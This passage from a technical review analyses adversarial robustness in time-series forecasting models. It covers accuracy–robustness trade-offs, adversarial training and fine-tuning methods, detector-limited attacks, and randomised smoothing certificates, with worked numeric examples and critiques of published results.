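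Ribeiro and colleagues explain why this happens in linear models. The formula for worst-case error is close to that of the lasso, a standard regression method that adds a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to the training error. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, adversarial training with a per-input budget gave almost the same weights as the lasso across the whole range of penalties. Statisticians use the lasso to improve accuracy on new data by stopping a model from fitting noise. Adversarial training provides some of this regularisation as a side effect.

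Suppose a forecaster for the series in the table is fitted by ordinary least squares to the last 84 values, although only the latest one matters. Fitting noise raises the clean squared error by roughly the number of weights divided by the number of training examples, or about 17% with 500 hours of data. The 83 useless weights are individually small, but their absolute values add up to about 4, so an attacker can move the forecast by about 4.9$\varepsilon$ instead of 0.9$\varepsilon$. Removing them improves both accuracy and robustness.

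With 50,000 hours of data, the useless weights raise clean error by less than 0.2%, too little for most tests to detect. They still add up to about 0.4, which increases the attacker's reach from 0.9$\varepsilon$ to 1.3$\varepsilon$. The harm to clean accuracy falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, while the extra sensitivity falls only in inverse proportion to its square root. A forecaster with plenty of data can therefore be about as accurate as possible and still have a lot of unnecessary sensitivity.

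If the developers have already regularised the undefended forecaster well, adversarial training has less noise left to remove and is more likely to raise clean error. Regularisation may also explain some of the fall in clean error in Anand and Pappas's fine-tuning runs. In the analysis by Ribeiro and colleagues, the budget that gives a good guarantee on clean prediction error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ for $p$ weights and $n$ examples, so it halves each time the amount of data quadruples. A defender with years of hourly data who wants protection against changes of half a standard deviation probably needs a budget far too large for regularisation alone to offset the loss of clean accuracy.

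A forecaster can also become less sensitive in directions that carry no predictive information without losing accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose one meter reaches the forecaster through two data feeds, so two of its inputs are always equal on clean data. Weights of 5.9 and −5.0 give the same clean forecasts as weights of 0.45 and 0.45, because both pairs sum to 0.9. But an attacker who can alter each feed separately by up to $\varepsilon$ can move the forecast by up to 10.9$\varepsilon$ with the first pair and 0.9$\varepsilon$ with the second. Both pairs have the same training error, so ordinary training can end at either.

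When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many sets of weights can fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then selects the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, provided the perturbations allowed in training are below a certain size. This makes the model more robust without reducing its accuracy on the training data, although its error on new data may rise or fall.

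The difference between successive readings is small, but a forecaster may need it because it shows which way the series is heading. If a series really follows the two-lag forecaster's rule, $\hat y = 1.6\,x_t-0.7\,x_{t-1}$, plus noise, the best forecaster that uses only the latest reading has a weight of 0.94. Switching to that forecaster reduces the furthest an attacker can move the forecast from 2.3$\varepsilon$ to 0.94$\varepsilon$, but it nearly doubles the clean squared error. Developers can't tell from the size of a difference whether a forecaster needs it, so they have to remove the forecaster's reaction to it and measure the clean error.

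Redundant inputs protect a forecast against only some attacks. Suppose ten thermometers measure the same temperature, and a forecaster replaces one weight of 0.9 with ten weights of 0.09. Clean error falls because the thermometers' errors partly cancel, but an attacker who can alter all ten readings by $\varepsilon$ can still move the forecast by 0.9$\varepsilon$. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean norm of the changes to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so spreading weight can help under one budget and do nothing under another. Redundancy is much more useful against an attacker who controls only some of the inputs. Altering one of the ten thermometers by $\varepsilon$ moves the forecast by only 0.09$\varepsilon$. A median can do better still, because the median of three sensors always lies between the two unaltered readings, however false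 the third is.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Most of the argument about whether the trade-off is inevitable concerns image classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it can be, using an invented task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One input equals the label 95% of the time. Many others are noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. With 10,000 of these weak inputs and means of ±0.03, a classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 can reverse every mean, and the same classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under that attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable input gets 95% with or without the attack.

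This mechanism does carry over to forecasters with long look-back windows, which can pool many weakly informative readings in the same way.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from real image datasets. They measured the distance between training images of different classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes pixel values by at most 0.031. A classifier that assigned each image to the nearest class would therefore get these training images right with or without the attack.

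Their experiments give some support to this. Adversarial training cut clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 83.5%, but the model still classified 99.8% of its clean training images correctly, so the loss was in generalising to new images. On a dataset of house numbers, adding dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to a robust training method called TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The undefended network with dropout still did better on clean images, at 96.7%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the existence of an accurate, robust classifier doesn't imply that any method could learn it from data.

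The argument from separated classes fails for forecasting, because there are no gaps between windows that lead to different futures. In the one-weight example, two windows whose latest readings differ by 0.01 have expected next values that differ by 0.009. A forecaster that ignores all such differences will be inaccurate. The diagnostic still applies, though. If a defended forecaster matches the undefended one on clean training windows but does worse on clean test windows, the lost accuracy probably comes from poor generalisation, and more data or regularisation may recover it. If it is already worse on the training windows, the defence may be suppressing responses to the input that are necessary for accurate forecasts.

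*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) identifies another cause of lost accuracy, which can arise even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the outcome exactly equals one input and doesn't depend on a second. Neither input varies in the training data, so a model fitted with the smallest possible weights gives both a weight of 0. Its squared error equals the variance of the first input, say 1. Suppose we add one correct training example in which both inputs and the outcome equal 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. If the second input has a variance of 10, the clean error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The added example is correct, but it makes the model less accurate because the model now gives weight to a high-variance input that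 doesn't affect the outcome.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the training data pin down every weight, or if all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The inputs of a forecaster are far from uncorrelated, so only plenty of varied data could offer that protection. They also propose a remedy, robust self-training. It uses an ordinary model to label extra unlabelled inputs and then trains a robust model on both sets, which keeps the robust model close to the ordinary one on clean inputs. For linear regression without noise, they prove that clean error doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, the results were less complete:

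| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The method recovered a little over half of the lost clean accuracy. Forecasters have fewer unlabelled inputs, because what followed nearly every past window is already recorded. Penalising a defended forecaster for departing from the undefended one's forecasts on clean inputs could still be useful.

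However, the proof by Raghunathan and colleagues assumes that changing the input leaves the true answer the same, as when a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Forecasting breaks this assumption, because a higher load reading normally means higher load in the next hour. Adversarial training pairs the altered reading with the load that followed the original reading, so the forecaster learns to respond too little to real changes, and more data doesn't correct this.

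The same difference may explain a conflict in the evidence. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. In the regression setting of Javanmard and colleagues, adversarial training went from improving clean accuracy to reducing it as data increased. Forecasting is closer to the regression setting, so it seems unwise to expect a larger training set to remove the loss of clean accuracy. The problem also remains in classification, where *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, a theoretical analysis of very simple transformers, names the accuracy–robustness trade-off as an open challenge.

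### Accurate and fragile forecasters

*TS-Fault*, the broadest comparison of accuracy and fragility in actual forecasters, reports a correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness, which looks like direct evidence of a trade-off. It tested 21 forecasters on six datasets of electricity, transformer and weather readings. Each forecaster predicted the next 96 steps from the previous 336, once using clean data and once using a faulted copy of the same window. Both predictions were scored against the original future values.

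The faults have four forms, at five levels of severity, and a scoring rule places them in the part of the window that matters most for prediction:

- a spike or shift in one series that also appears at the wrong time;
- an event to which related series respond with the wrong timing or sign;
- a change of trend, season and volatility, with readings missing around the change;
- a sensor failure whose errors spread to other series.

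The first two raised error by medians of only 3.7% and 0.1%, and the models ranked in almost the same order as on clean data (correlations of 0.93 and 0.95). The changed regime and the spreading failure raised error by medians of about 18,000% and 1,400%, and clean accuracy then barely predicted which models would do well (correlations of 0.03 and 0.06).

The negative overall correlation comes from ranking the models by their median percentage increase in error, which *TS-Fault* uses to stop a few extreme cases from dominating. By that measure, the rule that repeats the last value ranks fourth for robustness and iTransformer ranks last, even though iTransformer had the lower average squared error on faulted inputs (83, against 130 for the rule). Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between that average error and clean error is about 0.05. So the data support the claim that clean accuracy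 doesn't predict performance under severe faults, but not the stronger claim that accurate models do worse.

The ranking of the three time-series foundation models also depends on the measure. By average error on faulted inputs, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were the worst three of the 21 models, with errors between 153 and 166. By median percentage increase, TimesFM came 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. On clean data, TimesFM came second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, so only TimesFM was top-tier, although *TS-Fault* describes all three that way. N-BEATS, a much smaller network, was an exception to the supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It had the lowest clean error of all and came seventh for robustness.

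Two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, hardly reacted to any of the faults, but their errors on clean inputs were about 50 to 60% higher than the best model's. *TS-Fault* attributes this robustness to the way they smooth their inputs over time. Another likely reason is that their internal values stay within a fixed range, which limits how far even an enormous input can move the forecast. This limit would give little protection against an attacker who makes small changes within the normal range.

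These results are not good evidence about attacks, mainly because nobody optimised the faults against a particular forecaster, and the most damaging faults were far larger than the changes a careful attacker would make. Faults that rewrite the trend also penalise any forecaster that follows a new trend, because the new trend never continues in these tests, though it often does in real data.

These tests may involve a different trade-off. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), high accuracy under fixed conditions often relies on shortcut correlations that break when conditions change, and methods that discourage them reduce accuracy under the original conditions. For instance, a forecasting model might rely on two regions' loads always moving together. Removing that reliance would help if the loads stopped moving together, but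 the model could remain just as sensitive to small false changes in its latest reading.

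## Adversarial training and fine-tuning

Adversarial training teaches a forecaster using inputs altered to mislead it. At each step, the training program computes an attack on the current model, feeds the model the altered input window, and adjusts its parameters to bring the forecast closer to the true future values. This is the standard defence for image classifiers. Researchers have adapted it to forecasting in several ways, which differ mainly in the attacks they train on and how they try to protect accuracy on clean inputs.

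### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error. Adversarial training minimises the average error after the worst permitted attack on each window:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In one training step, the program draws a batch of past windows with their true futures. It holds the parameters fixed and runs PGD on each window for, say, ten steps. It then updates the parameters slightly to reduce the error between the forecasts from the altered windows and the true futures, and discards the perturbations because they were computed for the old parameters. PGD finds a damaging perturbation but not always the worst one, so a weak search during training can leave the forecaster vulnerable to a stronger search later.

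Suppose each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. In two training windows the latest reading is 1.0, but the next value is 0.8 in one and 1.0 in the other. The undefended model forecasts 0.9 both times, and ordinary training leaves its weight unchanged because the two errors cancel.

Under attack, the gradients no longer cancel. Where the truth was 0.8, the forecast is already too high, so the attacker raises the reading to 1.5, which raises the forecast to 1.35. Where the truth was 1.0, the attacker lowers the reading to 0.5, which lowers the forecast to 0.45. Both errors are now 0.55 in size. But the gradient of the squared error is twice the error times the reading, so it is 1.65 for the raised reading and −0.55 for the lowered one. The average is 0.55, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight falls from 0.900 to 0.8945. Over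 many windows it keeps falling to about 0.66, the weight with the lowest worst-case error.

### Changes that protect clean accuracy

The simplest change is to train on clean and attacked windows together. If a share $\lambda$ of the training loss comes from attacked windows, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),y\big).$$

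For the one-weight forecaster with a budget of 0.5, the best weight and its effects can be worked out for each share.

| Attacked share of the loss | Weight | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.86 | +0.7% | −3.7% |
| 50% | 0.76 | +10% | −10.5% |
| 100% | 0.66 | +30% | −12.3% |

Raising the share of attacked training windows from half to all triples the loss of accuracy on clean inputs and adds less than two percentage points of protection. That gain is too small to justify training only on attacked windows here, and a developer who cares about clean accuracy would probably start with a share well below half.

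Another option is to penalise movement of the forecast instead of attacked error:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),f_{\theta}(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the clean forecast close to the truth, and the second keeps the attacked forecast close to the clean one. TRADES, the robust training method for image classifiers, has this structure. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes in the forecast under attack. In the one-weight example with squared error, the penalty is $\beta\varepsilon^2w^2$, and the best weight is $0.9/(1+\beta\varepsilon^2)$, or 0.72 when $\beta$ = 1. The penalty doesn't use the true future, so noise in that future no longer affects how much training shrinks the weight. But it penalizes a correct response to a real change as much as a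 response to a fake one.

A developer can also hold the defended model close to the original. *LORE* (2025) does this for image encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use. It limits how far the embeddings may move during adversarial fine-tuning, and reports large gains in robustness with little loss of clean accuracy on image classification. For a forecaster, a developer could similarly minimise attacked error subject to a cap on the rise in clean error. A cap is easier to choose than $\lambda$ or $\beta$, because an operator can state how large a rise is tolerable but has no obvious way to pick an abstract constant. With a cap of 1%, the one-weight forecaster would end at a weight of about 0.86.

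Training with a smaller budget than the expected attack works in much the same way. If the program trains the one-weight forecaster on attacks of 0.1, the weight settles at 0.86. Clean error rises by 0.8%, and worst-case error under the full attack of 0.5 falls by 3.9%. Developers can also start with a budget of zero and raise it during training. A linear forecaster ends up with the same weights either way, but a neural network may not, since strong attacks early on can teach it to ignore its inputs before it has learned anything useful from them. A gradual increase also lets developers stop when clean error on a validation set reaches the tolerated margin.

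Brief fine-tuning takes a model already trained on clean data and adds a small number of adversarial steps. In the one-weight example, five steps on large batches with a learning rate of 0.01 bring the weight from 0.90 to about 0.86. This takes little compute, but if the steps are few and small, they can hardly do much harm or much good.

For a forecaster with one weight, each of these methods only picks a point on the same curve between clean and worst-case error. Forecasters with many weights leave more room for improvement, because a method can suppress responses that matter little for accuracy and keep the ones that matter a lot. The arithmetic suggests that training only against changes the attacker can make preserves the most clean accuracy.

 

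Suppose the one-weight forecaster also uses a reading from a neighbouring town, with a weight of 0.1, and the attacker can change only that reading. Training against changes to the neighbour's reading leaves the weight of 0.9 intact. If the two readings are uncorrelated and equally variable, even ignoring the neighbour's reading raises clean squared error by only 0.01, or about 5%, and removes the attacker's influence. Training against changes to both readings would raise clean error far more and leave the attacker with some influence.

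### Attacks through other series

Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, studied an attacker who tries to change the forecast for one series by altering only other series. Their motivating example is a trader who moves the predicted price of one stock by buying others. The forecaster is probabilistic and predicts many series together. The attacker may alter at most $\kappa$ of the other series, changing each reading by at most $\eta$, and tries to bring the expected forecast close to a chosen false value.

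Finding the best $\kappa$ series exactly is intractable, so Liu and colleagues first run PGD on all the series at once, including the target series, whose forecasts the attacker wants to change. They then add up the absolute changes to each non-target series, keep the changes to the $\kappa$ series with the largest totals, and undo the rest. In their illustration, altering series 5 shifts the forecast of series 1 without changing series 1's own readings.

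They also built an attacker that learns. A network reads the window and produces a random perturbation for each series, and a random switch decides whether to apply it. With $d$ series and learned values $\gamma_i$, the switch for series $i$ is on with probability

$$r_i=\frac{\kappa\sqrt{\gamma_i}}{\sqrt{d\sum_j\gamma_j}}.$$

These probabilities add up to at most $\kappa$, so the attacker alters no more than $\kappa$ series on average, though a single draw can exceed that. To guarantee with 90% probability that a draw stays within $\kappa$, Liu and colleagues would have to set the average at a tenth of $\kappa$, which would make the attacker much weaker.

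This construction is designed to let gradients pass through it, so the attacker and the forecaster can train against each other. The attacker adjusts its network to do more damage, and the forecaster adjusts its parameters to reduce that damage. Once trained, the attacker can produce a perturbation in one pass, whereas PGD needs many. However, the forecaster may learn to resist only the perturbations this network tends to produce, and a fresh search on each window could still find others that work.

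Liu and colleagues report that this defence and their version of randomised smoothing both worked better than the baseline defences they tried. But better results under attack don't show how much accuracy a defence loses on clean inputs. For example, a forecaster that ignored all the other series would resist every indirect attack, but it would lose whatever accuracy those series contribute. The same caution applies to *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (2023), which found lower error under attack after adversarial training in tests on power and weather data.

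### Perturbing internal representations

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation inside the network. Write the forecaster as an encoder $g$, which turns the window into internal values, followed by a head $h$, which turns those values into a forecast. Training then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)+\eta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

A single perturbation of the internal values is meant to represent many different attacks on the readings, including some that nobody thought of. Finding it also takes less compute, since each attack step only runs through the later layers.

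The budget $\rho$ does not correspond to a fixed change in the meter readings, though, so training can appear to succeed by scaling up the internal values without making the forecaster any safer. Suppose the encoder multiplies the latest reading by $a$ and the head multiplies the result by $b$, with $ab$ = 0.9. An internal perturbation of size $\rho$ moves the forecast by 0.9$\rho$ when $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.9, but by only 0.09$\rho$ when $a$ = 10 and $b$ = 0.09. A change of $\varepsilon$ in the actual reading moves the forecast by 0.9$\varepsilon$ in both cases. Developers can prevent this scaling by freezing the encoder or fixing the scale of its output, and in any case they should test the result with attacks on real inputs.

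Latent adversarial training has had encouraging results outside forecasting. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* reports that, on image classification, text classification and text generation, models trained this way were usually more robust to new attacks and performed better on clean data than models given ordinary adversarial training. Because this compares two defences, it doesn't show that performance on clean data matched that of an undefended model.

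The nearest evidence for forecasting comes from the December 2025 revision of Zhang and colleagues' work on time-series foundation models. They report that simple adversarial fine-tuning makes these models more robust, even with data from other domains. If this holds up, it matters a lot for operators who have too little data of their own to train a defence. However, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs becomes harder to measure, because one fine-tuned model may serve electricity, traffic and retail users at once. Fine-tuning that leaves accuracy on electricity unchanged could still reduce it on retail sales, so a test would have to measure clean error separately for each domain, including those not used in fine-tuning.

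Zhang and colleagues had earlier suggested that sparse internal structure and pretraining on several tasks might also help. The case for sparsity looks weak because random search did so much damage to TimeMoE, a sparse model, after PGD had failed.

### Training against an attacker who avoids detection

Anand and Pappas give the most detailed results on brief adversarial fine-tuning of a forecaster. Their model, Spacetime, is a state-space model, which updates an internal state with each new reading and runs that state forward to produce forecasts. They treat training as a game in which the defender commits to a forecaster and the attacker then responds with the most damaging attack that raises no extra alarms.

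Their main detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the window into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction triggers an alarm. The attack follows the gradient of the forecast error in small steps and stops when it reaches the detector's threshold. Fine-tuning then pairs the attacked windows with the true futures. For the electricity dataset, it used 1,000 attacked windows, or 3% of the training data. For the other three datasets, it used about 1%. The table gives MAE before and after fine-tuning.

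| Dataset | Clean MAE | Change | Attacked MAE | Change | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 48.18 → 46.36 | −3.8% | not reported → 224.86 | – | – → 178.5 |
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 → 0.01274 | +5.6% | 0.06922 → 0.06549 | −5.4% | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | −31% | 12.06 → 10.10 | −16% | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | −3.4% | 380.3 → 367.2 | −3.4% | 1.2 → 1.1 |

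Clean error fell on three of the four datasets after fine-tuning, but the results under attack (last column) are less favourable. On river flow, the forecaster became more accurate but also more sensitive, with an attack of the same size adding nearly twice as much error as before. On births, the attack added only 0.3% to the error before fine-tuning, so there was little to defend against. Traffic is the only dataset with both a damaging attack and a full set of figures. Its clean error rose, and its attacked error was still about five times its clean error after the defence.

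Anand and Pappas attribute the lower clean error to reduced overfitting. Their electricity results allow a partial check of this explanation, because they fine-tuned the same forecaster on three kinds of attack. The first had to avoid the autoencoder, the second had to keep the Euclidean norm of the forecast's error below a threshold, and the third had a conventional cap on perturbation size.

| Limit on the attack | Clean MAE | Attack size | Attacked MAE | Attacked MAE per unit of attack | Added error per unit of attack |
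|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 46.36 | 634 | 224.86 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Error norm | 46.20 | 236 | 107.87 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Perturbation size | 46.35 | 397 | 153.91 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

All three ended with nearly the same clean error, although the largest attack was almost three times the size of the smallest. This is consistent with the idea that any extra training would have produced the improvement, but Anand and Pappas report no control fine-tuned on clean data to test this.

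The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 10% in attacked MAE, is the difference between 0.35 and 0.39 in this comparison, so it is an improvement over another defended forecaster, not over an undefended one. It also depends on dividing the whole attacked error by the size of the attack. About 46 units of that error would be there without any attack, and dividing by a larger attack makes this fixed error look smaller. After subtracting it, the forecaster trained against the autoencoder does slightly worse than the one trained with a conventional cap. These results therefore give little support to the claim that detector-limited attacks make better training material.

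Anand and Pappas also conclude that the autoencoder gives stronger protection than the error-norm detector. An operator would probably care more about how much error an attacker can cause without an alarm, and there the autoencoder did worse, with an MAE of 224.86 against 107.87. It also raised four or five false alarms a month, while the error-norm detector raised two or three a year. But the error-norm detector's MAE depends more on its threshold than on the forecaster, because keeping the norm of a 12-hour error below 400 keeps the MAE below 400/√12, or about 115, regardless of the model's training. The forecast's true error is also unknown until those 12 hours have passed.

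All of these figures come from only 50 test windows per dataset. On river flow, the undefended forecaster's MAE was 10.62 on clean inputs but 8.89 under an attack limited by the error norm. An attack designed to increase error shouldn't reduce it by 16%, so the two numbers may come from different windows or different training runs. Either way, changes of 3 to 5% in the other rows could easily be noise.

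The same work includes a theoretical result that may stay useful longer than the experiments. Without the network's nonlinear parts, the forecast is a matrix $H$ times the window, and a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 can shift the forecast by at most the largest singular value of $H$. Anand and Pappas write $H$ in terms of the model's internal matrices and show what makes this value large. One cause is an unstable state, which grows each time the model runs it forward, so a small false change grows with the horizon. Developers could build a limit on this growth into the model without generating any attacks.

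Limiting the state's long-run growth factor to 0.9 per step would reduce accuracy on some series but perhaps not on others. In their test on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack grew with the horizon while the growth factor stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. A sine wave neither grows nor fades, so an accurate forecaster needs a factor close to 1, and forcing it down to 0.9 would make long forecasts fade towards zero. If the influence of past values fades in the process itself, the same limit might not reduce accuracy. The two-lag forecaster, for example, has a factor of about 0.84, which is already below the limit.

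### Real surges and false ones

Adversarial training can make a forecasting model less responsive to real changes as well as fake ones. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) studies a related problem with natural disturbances, some of which should affect the forecast and some of which shouldn't. Nobody optimised these disturbances against the model, so the results don't measure resistance to attack, but they do show that fine-tuning on unusual data can go badly.

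Their main dataset is daily cash withdrawals from 1,323 ATMs. They added artificial surges that rise quickly and then fade, like a real event. Some surges started in the first half of the look-back window and left the future unchanged. Others started near the end of the window and continued into the horizon, and in those cases they also changed the true future. The table gives MAE for the forecaster TimesNet, averaged over three seeds.

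| Training | Clean | Surge in the window only | Surge continuing into the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.232 | 0.276 | 0.369 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.504 | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| Co-TSFA | 0.231 | 0.268 | 0.357 |

Plain fine-tuning more than doubled the clean error, to 0.504. That model was fine-tuned on surges that continue, and it had presumably learned to predict surges whether or not one was under way. In a separate comparison on the same data, fine-tuning raised a percentage-based measure of clean error from 28.73 to 31.17, a relative increase of 8.5%. The doubling therefore reflects one kind of training data and is not typical of fine-tuning. Mixing in enough ordinary windows might have prevented much of the increase.

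Co-TSFA, the method Ekstrand and colleagues propose, adds a second term to the training loss. For each window $x$ with future $y$, it creates an altered pair $x'$ and $y'$, encodes both windows as internal values $z$ and $z'$, and penalises

$$\big|\,\mathrm{sim}(z,z')-\mathrm{sim}(y,y')\,\big|,$$

where sim measures similarity relative to the other examples in the batch. If a surge leaves the future unchanged, the internal values should stay put, and if the future changes, they should change too. This kept clean error at 0.231, but the gains on surges were small. Plain fine-tuning reduced the error on continuing surges by 22%, and Co-TSFA by 3%.

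Across six forecasters, Co-TSFA changed mean absolute error (MAE) on clean inputs by between −4.6% and +1.2%. In a larger test on ETTh1, with 15 seeds, it raised clean MAE from 0.225 to 0.229, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the increase is about 0.7% to 2.8%, which indicates a small loss of clean accuracy, although Ekstrand and colleagues report the increase as not significant and conclude that clean performance doesn't suffer.

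An attacker could also exploit a pattern in Co-TSFA's training data, where the surges that continue are the ones that start in the last 5 to 15% of the window. A forecaster that learns this pattern will predict that a late surge will continue, so an attacker who wants a falsely high forecast only has to fake a late surge. No training method can fully remove this problem when real and fake surges look the same in the data the forecaster receives.

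### Computing cost and unfamiliar attacks

Each PGD step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 11 times as much as ordinary training. With the 300 steps that Zhang and colleagues use for testing, it would take about 300 times as much, and a model that normally trains in a day would need most of a year. Brief fine-tuning avoids most of this computation, since one pass over 3% of the data with ten attack steps takes about a third as much as an ordinary pass over all of it.

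The extra compute also makes it harder to measure how much accuracy a defence loses on clean inputs. Showing that a defence raises clean error by less than 1% on ETTh1 takes about 60 pairs of training runs. If the defended run in each pair needs 11 times as much compute as the ordinary one, the whole test uses as much as 720 ordinary runs. This may be partly why papers on adversarial training so often report one or three runs.

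Using a single large attack step per batch would reduce the computation to about twice that of ordinary training. However, a network can learn to withstand that one step, for instance because its gradient becomes misleading close to clean inputs, and still be vulnerable to a longer search. Developers who use single-step training need to test with a stronger attack than they trained on.

Robustness also tends not to extend far beyond the kinds of change in the training data. Co-TSFA, trained only on smooth surges, had an MAE of 0.186 on traffic data with smooth surges confined to the window, against 0.514 for a rival method, RobustTSF. When isolated random spikes hit 30% of the readings instead, Co-TSFA did worse, with an MAE of 1.065 against 0.787. Adversarial training has the same weakness in principle. For instance, training a linear forecaster against small changes to every reading does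 not favor spreading its weight over ten thermometers, which would protect it from an attacker who controls only one.

The error measure used in training also affects which attacks a forecaster learns to resist. An attack that raises a single hour of a 12-hour forecast by 1.2 adds at most 0.1 to the MAE over the whole horizon, so training on the average error does little to make the forecaster resist it. Adding attacks on single hours to the training data would help, but it would require more computation and might increase error on clean inputs. The developer would still have to guess which false forecasts an attacker might want.

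## Randomised smoothing and guaranteed bounds on the forecast

Randomised smoothing forecasts from many noisy copies of the input and reports the mean or median. It is the main way to obtain a certificate for a large network. A certificate is a proved limit on how far any attack within a budget can move the forecast. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, because an attack that nobody tried during training may still work. Randomised smoothing also works with any forecaster, including one that the operator can't retrain.

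### The method and its guarantees

To smooth a forecaster, an operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading in the window, runs the forecaster on the noisy copy, and repeats this, say, 1,000 times with fresh noise. The smoothed forecast for each future step is the mean or median of the 1,000 results.

For the mean, let $f$ be the forecast for one future step and $g(x)=\mathbb{E}f(x+z)$ its average over the noise $z$. The slope of $g$ in a direction $v$ of length 1 is $\mathbb{E}[f(x+z)\,v\cdot z]/\sigma^2$. Since $v\cdot z$ averages to zero, subtracting the midpoint of the forecaster's range from $f$ changes nothing, and what remains is never larger than half the range. The average size of $v\cdot z$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

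$$|\text{slope of } g|\le\frac{\text{range}}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\text{range}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

If forecasts always lie between −3 and 3 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, an attack can move the smoothed forecast by at most about 4.8 per unit of its Euclidean length. This guarantee is weak, because the one-weight forecaster moves by only 0.9 per unit even without a defence.

The median has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the range. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, derived it for networks that locate objects in images. Take any level $r$ and the share $p$ of noisy forecasts that fall below it. An attack of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ moves the centre of the noise by $\varepsilon$, which can reduce that share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma)$ at worst, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.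 If $p$ starts at $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$, at least half of the forecasts still fall below $r$ after the attack, so the median does too. The same argument works from below. Writing $q_p$ for the value that a share $p$ of the clean noisy forecasts fall below,

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}\ \le\ \text{attacked median}\ \le\ q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, the limits are about the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy forecasts. An operator with 1,000 noisy forecasts would sort them and take roughly the 285th and 716th as the limits, which allows for sampling error with 95% confidence on each side. The operator can do this with a window that may already have been tampered with. If the attack is within the budget, the smoothed forecast from the true readings lies inside the interval.

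### Where the clean cost comes from

A smoothed forecaster can have a certificate and still be as sensitive to attack as it was before smoothing. Smoothing a linear forecaster, for example, changes neither its forecast nor its sensitivity, because the noise averages to zero. The noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$, so the certified upper limit lies exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ above the clean forecast, which is as far as an attacker could have moved the undefended forecaster. For the two-lag forecaster and an attack of size 0.25, this distance is 0.44.

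Even here, using a limited number of copies slightly increases the error on clean inputs. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, sampling error raises the one-weight forecaster's clean squared error by about 1% with 100 copies and about 0.1% with 1,000.

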